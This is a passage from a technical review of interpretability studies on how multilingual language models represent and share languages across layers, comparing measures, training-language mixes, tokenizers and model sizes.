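To test the measures, Holmström and colleagues trained each of the 21 models on five tasks in English and scored it in up to nine other languages. They ranked the models by average score and compared this ranking with the one from each measure using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Measure | Rank correlation | After controlling for size | Without OPT | Significant when shuffled within families? |
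|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | No |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No (p = 0.056) |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | No |

The last column shows whether each measure predicts transfer among models of the same family, and not just differences between families, such as Qwen3 outperforming OPT. Only ILO does, and it also correlates with transfer on each of the five tasks separately. The researchers recommend ILO for these reasons, but note that none of this evidence is causal.

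The within-family result is less convincing than it looks, because ILO ranks the BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3 models in the same order as their sizes. In XGLM, the only family where the two orders differ, size still predicts transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.90 according to the published task scores, but ILO does not (−0.10). XGLM-7.5B has the lowest ILO in its family and the best transfer. The control for size doesn't rule out size as the explanation, because it pools the families instead of comparing models within each one.

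A comparison of languages within a single model is more persuasive because it holds size fixed. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with higher ILO tended to have better transfer, with a median correlation of 0.68. Vocabulary overlap with English explained little of this. The amount of training text might still explain some of it, because having more text could raise both a language's ILO and its transfer.

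ILO is therefore the best supported of these four measures, but it may not be the best available. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) reports that its neuron-based measure, NeuronXA, tracks performance and transfer better than CKA and ANC, but Holmström and colleagues did not test NeuronXA. ILO also counts tokens that look the same in many languages. In the mixtures of Shani and Basirat, the tokens that most strongly resembled another language were mainly punctuation and names. Such tokens could easily have neighbours from several languages without sharing any meaning with them.

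### The methods compared

The table shows which of the four claims about a layer each method tests: that language identity can be recovered from it, that language identity is prominent in it, that it decodes into words of a particular language, or that the model uses the language signal.

| Method | Claim tested | Typical layer profile | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Recoverable | High throughout, with a clearer dip in the middle for single tokens and few examples | It can succeed on a faint signal that the model ignores |
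| Subspace distance, with means matched | Prominent, but only as a difference in shape | Lowest in or just after the middle | Sampling error, and directions with almost no variance |
| Nearest neighbours, including ILO | Prominent | Most mixing in the middle | Tokens that languages share, such as punctuation |
| Gaussian mixture after PCA | Prominent in the retained directions | Mixing in the middle of BLOOM and Qwen3, almost none in XGLM | PCA can discard the directions that hold the language |
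| CKA and ANC | None directly; they compare how languages arrange meanings | The peak moves from model to model | Both ignore language means, and a few large directions can dominate CKA |
| Logit lens | Decodes into words | In Llama-2, no language at first, then English, then the output language | The output layer may not suit intermediate hidden states |
| Tuned lens | Decodes into words | More of the text's own language and less English than with the logit lens | The correction can anticipate the final output |
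| Language-specific neurons | The model uses the signal, if researchers switch the neurons off | Many in late layers and few in the middle, with an early cluster in some models | The selection rule can exclude whole layers |
| Activation patching | The model uses the signal | Output language settled about 40% of the way through Llama-2-7B, later in Gemma-3-4B for languages other than English | Unpatched tokens still carry the original language |
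| Steering by editing hidden states | The model uses the signal | Works across a wide range of layers | An edit persists, so the best layer to edit need not be where the model settles the language |

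## How do the pretraining languages change the pattern?

Llama-2 and BLOOM differ in much more than their training languages, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the languages. A few groups have trained models that differ only, or almost only, in their training languages, and most of these models have 1 billion parameters or fewer.

### English in Llama-2, several languages in BLOOM

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, using factual questions such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". At each layer, it used an automatic detector to identify the language of each of the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest.

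English tokens dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama-2, while the same layers of BLOOM gave a mixture of Latin-script languages, including English, French, Spanish and German. The language of the question made little difference in either model. The obvious explanation is that English makes up a far larger share of Llama-2's training data than of BLOOM's.

BLOOM's corpus has no category for German, so the detector probably mislabelled some of the tokens it identified as German. A fragment of three or four Latin letters could belong to many languages. The exact mixture of languages is therefore unreliable, but English probably doesn't dominate. Tamo and colleagues also found that English never led in BLOOM-7.1B, which is about the size of Llama-2-7B, so BLOOM-560M's small size is unlikely to be the reason.

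The two models also switch to the language of the answer at different depths. In Llama-2, the correct answer and its English equivalent both rose in the rankings from about layer 12, and English began to fall at layer 28, or 88% of the way through. In BLOOM-560M, the switch happened between layers 15 and 19, or 63% to 79% of the way through. The models differ in size as well as training data, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. It also uses English as the marker of the shared stage, which suits Llama-2 better than BLOOM.

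One apparent difference between Llama-2 and BLOOM comes from punctuation. Wang and colleagues compared the hidden states of each prompt's last token, and every prompt ends in a colon. Llama-2 usually treats the colon as a separate token, so most languages start with the same vector and look very similar in the early layers. Chinese and Japanese are exceptions because they use a different colon. BLOOM often joins the colon to the word before it, so its languages look less similar in the early layers. These curves are therefore weak evidence of how much the early layers of either model share between languages.

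Both models made errors while switching to the output language. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Replacing the last layers with a linear map, fitted for each language on questions the model had answered correctly, raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. BLOOM's more balanced training mixture evidently didn't remove this weakness, though BLOOM-560M is too small for a fair test.

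### Models specialised in other languages

If the balance of languages in pretraining determines which words appear in the middle layers, a model trained mostly on Japanese should show Japanese there. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* with two kinds of model for each of four languages. Developers made the first kind by continuing to train an English-centred model in that language, and the second by training a model on both English and that language from the start.

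| Language | Continued training | Text in that stage | Trained from scratch | English / own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow-13B | 90% Japanese, 10% English | LLM-jp-3-13B | 45.8% / 48.6% |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2-13B | 100% Chinese | Baichuan2-13B | undisclosed |
| French | Claire-Mistral-7B | 100% French | Lucie-7B | 33.3% / 32.1% |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic-7B | 75% Arabic, 25% English | Jais-6.7B | 59.0% / 29.4% |

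Each model had to supply a missing word from its description, with both the description and the answer in the language the model specialises in. Llama-2 passed through English before reaching the answer, as in earlier studies. The models with continued training showed both English and their specialist language, but English was stronger in most of them. The models trained from scratch mainly showed their specialist language, though Lucie sometimes gave English words a higher probability than French ones.

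Swallow is the closest thing here to a before-and-after experiment. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that Swallow's developers started from Llama-2, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and added only 100 billion. English still makes up about 86% of Swallow's total training text, and Japanese about 4%. Japanese nevertheless appeared in the middle layers, so a language's overall share can't be all that matters, and what the model learned last seems to matter more.

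In Jais and Lucie, the balance between languages did not always match their shares of the pretraining data. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic but still mainly showed Arabic, while Lucie was trained on equal amounts of English and French but sometimes favoured English. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some of their English answers are also valid French words, which would inflate the figure for English in Lucie.

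The models' different vocabularies are a more general problem. In the earlier version, all three models had 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and a width of 5,120, but Llama-2's vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, Swallow's 43,176 and LLM-jp's 96,867. The researchers scored each word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a Japanese word that is a single token scores 0.5, while one split into three tokens scores 0.125. A model with more Japanese tokens can therefore appear to favour Japanese more strongly than it does. This matters most for the gap between Llama-2 and LLM-jp, and less for Swallow, which added about 11,000 tokens to Llama-2's vocabulary.

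The researchers also had the models translate between languages. When translating the French "préparation" into Chinese (准备), Llama-2 showed the English fragment "prepar" in its middle layers, while LLM-jp-3 showed the Japanese 準備. Across many language pairs, earlier layers favoured whichever of the model's main languages was closer to the source, and later layers favoured the one closer to the target. However, 準備 is also the Traditional Chinese form of the word, so some of the "Japanese" in these tests could be Chinese.

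A later comparison of reasoning models is consistent with this pattern. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of each model's reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models specialised in Japanese. The lens again couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese characters, so the study compares English only with all other languages combined.

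### Varying the share of English

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues changed the mix of training languages and kept the rest of the model fixed. They trained four models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text and the other four languages sharing the remainder equally. They trained a fifth on equal amounts of the other four languages, without English. All five had 12 layers, about 178 million parameters and the same vocabulary of 119,547 tokens, built from equal amounts of each language.

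A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that imitates a model's feed-forward parts using sparse features. For one token, it computes:

z_j = ReLU(E_j x_j + b_j)

m̂_k = Σ_{j≤k} D_{j→k} z_j + c_k

Here x_j is the input to the feed-forward part of layer j, and each number in z_j is the activation of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second formula estimates the feed-forward output of layer k from the features of that layer and all earlier ones, so a feature can contribute to several later layers. This lets researchers trace how one feature influences another.

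To score how multilingual a feature is, the researchers took the 100 text sequences that activated it most, calculated the proportion in each language, and computed the entropy of those proportions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature whose sequences are half French and half German scores 0.43, and one whose sequences are split evenly between all five languages scores 1. They averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

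The average was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English. The model without English followed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. This is the best evidence that middle layers can share features between languages without English as a hub. Arabic and Chinese share little vocabulary with each other or with French and German, so shared words are unlikely to explain the peak.

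Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the sharing of middle layers across languages a fundamental property of the architecture. Their 4-layer models, trained on children's stories, don't support this, because every layer had a similar score. The researchers suggest that the pattern needs a minimum depth to appear. This is plausible, but these models were also trained on different text from the deeper ones. They don't report scores for an untrained model, which would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture alone.

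Vocabulary partly explains the low scores in the early layers. Most features in layer 0 respond to a single token, and a feature that responds only to a French word will look specific to French even if it does nothing to identify the language. The tokenizer also splits Arabic words into more pieces than English ones despite the balanced vocabulary (an average of 1.97 tokens per word, against 1.53), and the Arabic pieces rarely match meaningful parts of words. The first few layers have to combine these pieces before the model can do much with the meaning.

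In the late layers, the study found a small set of features for each language that are active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. They are mostly inactive at the start of a text, where the language may still be ambiguous. These features draw on language information from early features and the token embeddings, so that information has to pass through the shared middle layers. When one language's late features were switched off and another's were added, words in the second language ranked much higher in the model's predictions. Getting exactly the right word usually required further changes or a search for the right intervention strength.

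The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, much as Tang and colleagues found fewer neurons for English in Llama-2.

### What the share of English did change

The mix of pretraining languages affected how well the model used the shared features in a given language. When English made up 90% of the text, the Arabic version of the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is" did not activate a group of features for men and women that the prompt activated in most other languages. With 50% English, the group appeared in Arabic too. Adding these features by hand to the 90% model produced the right answer. This result is more an illustration than a measurement, because the researchers assembled the feature groups manually from a small number of prompts.

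Increasing the share of English also reduced the amount of Arabic. Of 3.55 billion training tokens, about 710 million were Arabic when English made up 20% of the mixture, and 89 million when it made up 90%. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates the two effects in models with 1.1 billion parameters. When the amount of text in other languages stayed the same, raising English to as much as 60% of the data didn't harm performance in those languages. The missing features are therefore more likely due to the lack of Arabic than to the abundance of English, although that study measured performance and not hidden states.

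Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rises from 77% to 84% as the share of English grows. These figures don't fit their definition of a language-specific feature, which is that at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Under this definition, a feature could belong to both French and English only if exactly half of its sequences were in each language, so the overlap should be close to zero. Without knowing how they calculated the percentages, we can't use them as evidence that a larger share of English makes the other languages' representations more like English ones.

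### Changing only the tokenizer

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may account for some of what looks like an effect of the training languages. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers, some on one language and others on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Each tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens but covered 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages has more tokens for each, so it splits their words into fewer pieces.

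They measured alignment as the proportion of sentences that have their own translation as the best match, in both directions:

μ = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ S_ii > max_{j≠i}(S_ij, S_ji) ]

S_ij is the cosine similarity between sentence i in one language and sentence j in the other, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds. A layer can score highly on this measure and still separate the languages, because translations can be each other's best match even with a constant offset between the two languages.

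Tokenizers that covered fewer languages gave much higher alignment in layers 0 to 8. In layers 9 to 15, alignment was high with every tokenizer. For English and German, alignment first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, then at layers 12, 11 and 10 as coverage narrowed. Chinese alignment, however, was lower with the two-language tokenizer than with the five-language one. The researchers suggest that Chinese needs relatively few characters, so extra vocabulary mostly goes to character combinations that add little.

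Better tokenizers also made the models better overall, which could have explained the gain in alignment. But about three-quarters of the gain remained after controlling for each model's quality in the partner language. The researchers trained only one model per configuration, but the five-language tokenizer did better than the 419-language one in all four language pairs.

Higher alignment didn't make the second language more useful. Compared with training on one language alone, adding English helped French, made little difference to German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer the model used. Poor tokenization therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between pairs that share an alphabet and pairs that don't. Alignment in these layers also poorly predicts how much one language helps another, at least in models of this size.

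Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested a more extreme case. They made two copies of English that had the same words, split in the same way, but used separate sets of tokens. A model with 360 million parameters learned invented facts in one copy, such as what a fictional company sells, and was tested on them in the other. Seeing a fact in the other copy helped essentially not at all compared with seeing it in the copy used for the test. The result was the same for a model with 7 billion parameters.

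The vectors for the two sets of tokens had a similar overall structure, but matching words didn't have matching vectors. Forcing half of each vector to be identical in both copies raised the value of an exposure in the other copy to 83% of that of a direct exposure. Separate vocabularies can therefore divide a model's knowledge even when the languages have identical grammar and meanings. The experiment doesn't show at which layers this happens.

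Von Rad and colleagues gave each language longer, more meaningful tokens, while Gaber and colleagues removed the tokens that languages have in common. A large multilingual vocabulary like BLOOM's could do both, with opposite effects on sharing.

### Adding a second language

A second language can also change how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. All had 310 million parameters, 12 layers and the same tokenizer. The study placed 1,000 English concepts along 50 scales, such as red to white, and compared their positions between models.

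Independently trained models use different coordinates, so at each layer the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible, using 3,000 common English words that were not among the 1,000 concepts. They then subtracted the typical difference between English-only models that started from different random values.

The remaining difference was small at the input, largest in the middle layers on average, and smaller again near the end. Scaling all vectors to the same length left the peak in the middle. This fits the idea that languages share the middle layers, because we wouldn't expect a second language to affect those layers most if they handled English separately. However, the difference measures the positions of concepts, not how strongly a layer encodes language identity.

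The controls leave some doubt about the cause because neither can match the two models on both total training and amount of English. The median difference was 0.16 to 0.18 when the models had the same amount of English, but the bilingual model then had twice as much training in total. The median difference was 0.32 to 0.53 when they had the same total training, but the bilingual model then had half as much English. Replacing the second language with shuffled text or computer code would help show whether the language itself matters.

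The finding also depends on the measure. Positions along the scales differed far more in the contextual hidden states than in the token embeddings. But when Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the difference was smaller in the hidden states (0.015) than in the embeddings (0.029). The second language may shift concepts along particular scales while leaving their nearest neighbours mostly the same.

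### Data, tokenizer or something else?

The balance of training languages best explains why English words appear in Llama-2's middle layers. English doesn't dominate in BLOOM, and further training on Japanese made Japanese appear in the middle layers of a Llama-2 model. Applying the logit lens to models like those of Harrasse and colleagues, which differ only in their mix of training languages, would strengthen the evidence. The shared representation in the middle layers doesn't depend on English, since it also formed without any English in the training data.

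The tokenizer probably explains several differences in the early layers, including the high similarity in Llama-2 between prompts that end with the same colon. It can also change the depth at which translations become aligned. The better match between probe directions and Chinese tokens in Qwen, which appears outside the early layers, also looks like a vocabulary effect.

Vocabulary size might also partly explain why Llama-2 has a cluster of language-specific neurons in its first layers and Llama-3.1 doesn't. The early neurons may help reassemble words that Llama-2's small vocabulary splits. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and would need less of this. But vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B's vocabulary is about as small as Llama-2's and Armstrong and colleagues found only late clusters in that model.

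The low-distance band comes later in BLOOM-7.1B than in Llama-2-7B, by about 12% of the depth, which is harder to explain. A change of tokenizer moved the alignment of English and German by three layers out of 16, or 19% of the depth, so a tokenizer difference could produce a shift this large. But more vocabulary for a language brought alignment earlier, and BLOOM has far more vocabulary for most of its languages than Llama-2 does, so we would expect its band to come earlier. Alignment and subspace distance measure different things, so the tokenizer could still be the cause, but this result doesn't support that explanation. The higher subspace distances in XGLM and BLOOM also remain unexplained, since sampling error and vocabulary could both contribute.

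Holmström and colleagues describe three sharing patterns, of which the minimal sharing in OPT is the easiest to attribute to training data, since OPT was trained mainly on English. The difference between BLOOM and XGLM is harder to explain. BLOOM-7.1B shows concentrated sharing and XGLM-7.5B doesn't, although both had broad multilingual training with about a third of the text in English, and both have vocabularies of around 250,000 tokens. The choice of languages may contribute, but architecture and training settings are at least as likely to be responsible, and none of these experiments varied them.

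## Do larger or longer-trained models separate languages more?

Zhang and colleagues found larger subspace distances in XGLM-7.5B than in XGLM-564M, and they suggest that larger models may be better at telling languages apart. But Holmström and colleagues found that in most model families, larger models mix languages more. Holmström's evidence is better, because the subspace distance Zhang used rises with a model's width even if the languages are no more different. Longer training also tends to increase mixing in the middle layers, though some of the sudden changes researchers report may come from how they measured them.

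### Width and subspace distance

The hidden states of XGLM-564M have 1,024 numbers, and those of XGLM-7.5B have 4,096. The subspace distance adds up one squared term per dimension and takes the square root of the total. Suppose that in both models, Spanish has 1.6 times the variance of English in every direction. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, so the distances are:

XGLM-564M: 0.47 × √1,024 ≈ 15

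XGLM-7.5B: 0.47 × √4,096 ≈ 30

The distance doubles, although the two languages differ by the same ratio in every direction.

Sampling error makes the problem worse because it grows in proportion to the width, not its square root. Both models share a tokenizer, so the earlier estimate of 30,000 tokens per language applies to both. With that many tokens, sampling error alone is about 8 in XGLM-564M and 33 in XGLM-7.5B. Combining this error with the example, as the square root of the sum of their squares, gives distances of about 17 and 45.

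Zhang and colleagues report a distance of about 47 for layer 16 of XGLM-7.5B. If we remove the expected sampling error and assume the same difference per direction in the smaller XGLM-564M, its distance should be about 18.5. It would have to be well below 18.5 to suggest that the larger model separates languages more. Zhang and colleagues plot the smaller model's distances without listing the values, and they don't correct for width. Converting each distance into an equivalent stretching factor, as Chang and colleagues did for XLM-R, would remove the effect of adding up more dimensions, but not the sampling error.

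Keeping only the directions that hold 90% of a language's variance, as Zhang and colleagues describe, probably widens the gap between the smaller and larger models' distances. Holmström and colleagues needed 297 directions to reach 90% in XGLM-564M and 1,690 in XGLM-7.5B. If the sum covered only these directions, a ratio of 1.6 would give distances of about 8 and 19, making the larger model's distance 2.4 times the smaller one's instead of twice.

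The discarded directions could matter even more. Since the formula fails on zero variances, the software presumably replaces them with a small value. If that value were a millionth of the variance in the other directions, a dozen directions kept for one language but not the other would be enough to produce a distance of 48. The distance would then mostly reflect how many directions were kept for only one of the two languages, and a wider model can easily have more of them.

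Even a corrected increase would be weak evidence that larger models distinguish languages better. The distance does not include the language means, which carry much of the difference between languages. A linear probe also distinguished ten languages with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of XGLM-564M, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Mixing at different sizes

ILO, the nearest-neighbour measure that Holmström and colleagues recommend, doesn't sum differences across dimensions, and it uses the same number of tokens at every model size. The table gives each model's highest ILO and the normalised depth where it occurs.

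| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Highest ILO | Depth of the highest ILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M / 350M / 1.3B / 2.7B / 6.7B | 0.09 / 0.10 / 0.11 / 0.13 / 0.15 | 0% / 0% / 63% / 59% / 59% |
| BLOOM | 560M / 1.1B / 1.7B / 3B / 7.1B | 0.25 / 0.30 / 0.32 / 0.36 / 0.40 | 50% / 58% / 63% / 57% / 57% |
| XGLM | 564M / 1.7B / 2.9B / 4.5B / 7.5B | 0.26 / 0.35 / 0.39 / 0.44 / 0.24 | 46% / 46% / 23% / 40% / 53% |
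| Qwen3 | 0.6B / 1.7B / 4B / 8B / 14B | 0.35 / 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.63 / 0.66 | 54% / 54% / 31% / 50% / 60% |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 0.70 | 28% |

In OPT, BLOOM and Qwen3, ILO rises with every increase in model size. Assuming almost every language appears among the neighbours of almost every other, the share of tokens with at least three other languages nearby rises from about 14% to 25% in BLOOM and from about 21% to 49% in Qwen3. ILO also rises from 0.35 in XGLM-1.7B to 0.39 in XGLM-2.9B, although the two models have the same width, so width isn't the only cause.

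In BLOOM, some of the rise in the ten-language average may come from the larger models learning more of four languages that the smaller ones barely learned. These four, which include German and Turkish, aren't on BLOOM's list of training languages. From the smallest to the largest BLOOM model, perplexity falls from 167 to 36 on German and from 329 to 58 on Turkish. A model that has barely learned Turkish can't place a Turkish word near its translations.

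XGLM-7.5B is the exception, with a slightly lower ILO than XGLM-564M, so the larger model doesn't mix languages more in the pair behind the claim about size. But the low value seems fairly superficial. When Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned XGLM-7.5B on English tasks, ILO at the same layer rose to between 0.42 and 0.53, depending on the task. The same training left XGLM-564M between 0.23 and 0.34. A few directions in which languages differ greatly might be enough to keep their tokens apart in the original XGLM-7.5B, though nobody has tested this.

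Model families also differ in more than size. Qwen3-0.6B has about the same ILO as BLOOM-3B, with a fifth of the parameters. Qwen3's training data contained about 36 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as BLOOM's, so the amount of training may matter as much as the number of parameters. The data and architecture also differ, so this comparison can't show how much each factor contributes.

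*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion about size with a different method. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The paper reports that shared circuits of this kind play a bigger part in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller and weaker model. This agrees with the trend in ILO, but a comparison of two models can't show whether size, data or length of training made the difference.

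### The jump in BLOOM-1.1B

Holmström and colleagues measured 30 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the five sizes of BLOOM and 29 from SmolLM3-3B. In BLOOM-1.1B, λ, the proportion of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own language's, rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000. In BLOOM-560M, it never went above 0.26. The researchers conclude that sharing between languages emerges abruptly and that BLOOM needs between 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters for this to happen. They don't extend this threshold to other families, because λ reaches 0.92 in Qwen3-0.6B.

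The change may not have been abrupt, because there was no checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and λ could have risen steadily between them. The paper's main text describes ILO as jumping at the same time, but its appendix describes a more gradual rise.

λ also probably wasn't measuring sharing, since it tends to become high once two directions hold 98% of the variance. The jump in BLOOM-1.1B could just mark the point in training when two directions passed 98%. BLOOM-3B and BLOOM-7.1B already had a band of layers with high λ at step 1,000, which seems very early for a model to have learned what dozens of languages have in common.

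The apparent size threshold may come from the same rule. At the layer where λ peaks in the finished BLOOM-560M, two directions hold 90% of the variance, but it takes 20 to reach 98%. In BLOOM-1.1B, two directions reach both levels. A 90% rule would keep two directions in each model, and λ would probably be much higher in BLOOM-560M. This evidence suggests that the models differ in degree, and it gives no clear reason to think that only the larger one can share representations. The abrupt change in the Gaussian mixtures for Apertus-8B raises a similar concern, although the logit lens results changed at about the same time in that model.

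In SmolLM3-3B, λ was already 0.81 at the first checkpoint, less than 1% of the way through training, so these checkpoints can't show how the pattern began. The last stage of training, which focused on reasoning, extended the band of high λ from 22 layers to 30.

Training after pretraining can also increase language mixing. The BLOOMZ models are BLOOM models further trained to follow instructions, which raised the highest ILO by 0.09 to 0.15 at every size. The 560M version reached 0.37, about the same as the original BLOOM-3B. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, instruction tuning changed ILO by no more than 0.03, perhaps because these models already mixed languages much more than BLOOM did.

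### From Spanish earthquakes to earthquakes

Riemenschneider and Frank provide better evidence that BLOOM-560M changed during the same period. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", collected English sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated them into BLOOM's other languages. For each language, they scored every feed-forward neuron by how well its activation separated sentences with a given concept from sentences without it.

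If the model represented earthquakes separately in each language, the best neurons for the concept in Spanish would mostly differ from the best ones in Chinese. BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would have two or three in common. In the trained model, the top 500 for one language and the top 500 for another had about 83 in common on average, or one in six. The overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17, the same layers where Zhang and colleagues found low distances between languages when they compared the shapes of their representations in this model.

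In BLOOM-560M, the neuron scores for different languages became much more similar between steps 1,000 and 100,000, then changed little up to step 400,000. BLOOM-7.1B and a 257-million-parameter model that Riemenschneider and Frank trained themselves followed the same trend. λ did not detect this change in BLOOM-560M, where it showed no transition.

Language also became harder to identify from single tokens during training. At step 1,000, a linear probe identified the language well at every layer, and slightly better in deeper ones. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen in the first layer and the middle layers but was about the same in the last layers. The decline may only mean that the language signal became fainter.

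To see what the concept neurons do, Riemenschneider and Frank set the top 500 neurons for a concept to their typical levels in sentences about it, then had the model generate text from only a start marker. With the earthquake neurons found using Spanish sentences, the model generated text about earthquakes in Spanish at step 10,000 and in English at step 400,000. Across all 200 concepts, Spanish was the most common output language at the earlier checkpoint and English at the later one.

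The selection compared Spanish sentences only with other Spanish sentences, so it didn't favour neurons that merely respond to Spanish. The Spanish output at step 10,000 therefore means that neurons for a concept must still have been partly language-specific. The later switch to English is weaker evidence that the concept itself is English, because English is the most common language in BLOOM's training data and the model may just default to it when the neurons no longer favour a language. Neurons found with Swahili sentences never led to much Swahili output, so the move from language-specific to shared neurons is clearest for languages with plenty of data.

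Riemenschneider and Frank explain the sharing as compression, arguing that a model with limited capacity can't keep a separate copy of every concept for each language. If so, smaller models should share more, but ILO shows the reverse in most families. Larger models also learn more from the same text, which could hide an effect of limited capacity. Even so, compression doesn't explain why the larger BLOOM and Qwen3 models mix languages more.

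### A matching test on XLM-R

To follow XLM-R through its training, de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, used a test that needs no trained classifier. It compares the average hidden states of three sentences, such as:

- X: "The weather is nice today."
- A: "I need to buy groceries."
- B: "Je dois acheter des provisions."

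X and A are English sentences, and B is a French translation of A. The model passes if X is closer to A than to B. Because A and B have the same meaning, subject matter should not make X closer to either. Random guessing would be right half the time.

A second test measures whether the model captures meaning. X is still the English sentence about the weather, A is now its French translation, and B is still the French sentence about groceries. The model passes if X is closer to A than to B. Since A and B are both in French, the result can't depend on which language they are in. De Seyssel and colleagues ran each test on about 100,000 triples per language pair, for 630 pairs.

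A model can score high on the language test even if its language signal is small. In the earlier toy model, language made up only 2% of the variance, but A would always be closer to X than B would, because A and B have identical meaning numbers and B has the wrong language number. In a real model, translations also differ in other ways, and these differences can outweigh a small language signal. The score therefore depends on how large the signal is relative to these other differences.

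Averaged over layers, XLM-R's score for language fell quickly early in training and later partly recovered, while its score for meaning rose steadily. At first, the language score was high in most layers. By the end of training, it was highest in the lower layers, fell to a plateau in the upper ones and rose again in the last. As in BLOOM, training reduced the language signal mainly in layers away from the output.

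The two models differ in their first layers, where language became hard to identify in BLOOM but stayed easy to identify in XLM-R. The matching test averages over a whole sentence, which makes language easier to detect, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because accuracy was also high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle when Riemenschneider and Frank probed single tokens in XLM-R. One likely reason is that XLM-R processes each token using context from both sides, while BLOOM uses only the context before it.

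The partial recovery in XLM-R shows that longer training doesn't always make languages less distinct. The language signal may have grown stronger again. But the score would also rise if the signal stayed the same and translations became more alike in every other respect, which is plausible because the meaning score was improving.

The recovery may make the model worse at some tasks. De Seyssel and colleagues trained classifiers to label parts of speech and looked for the best checkpoint for each language. For 29 of 36 languages, the checkpoint with the lowest language score came closer to the best accuracy than the final checkpoint did. Languages that were easier to tell apart also transferred less well to each other on this task, though not on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These correlations come from one model with 270 million parameters, so they can't show whether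 a larger XLM-R would behave the same way.

### Does size move the bands?

Model size seems to affect how much a model mixes languages more than where it mixes them. In BLOOM, ILO peaks between 50% and 63% of the way through at every size, and the low-distance bands of the 560M, 1.7B and 7.1B models nearly coincide. In Qwen3, the peak ranges from 31% to 60%, with no steady trend across sizes. Llama-2 offers the clearest comparison for models above 14 billion parameters. Its language-specific neurons have almost the same distribution over normalised depth at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Logit-lens outputs are also mostly English across the middle of both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, though the prompt's language recovers more clearly near the end of the larger model.

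XGLM-2.9B is the main outlier. Its ILO peaks early, at layer 11, and its low-distance band is also early. XGLM-564M also peaks at layer 11, but XGLM-4.5B, which has 48 layers like XGLM-2.9B, peaks at layer 19, so XGLM models do not all take the same number of layers to bring languages together.

Larger BLOOM models have a wider band of layers with high λ. Since λ can rise without more sharing, the wider band may only mean that two directions dominate the variance in more layers. Further training can move the peak of λ more than size does. In BLOOM-7.1B, instruction tuning shifted the peak from layer 16 to layer 23 of 30.
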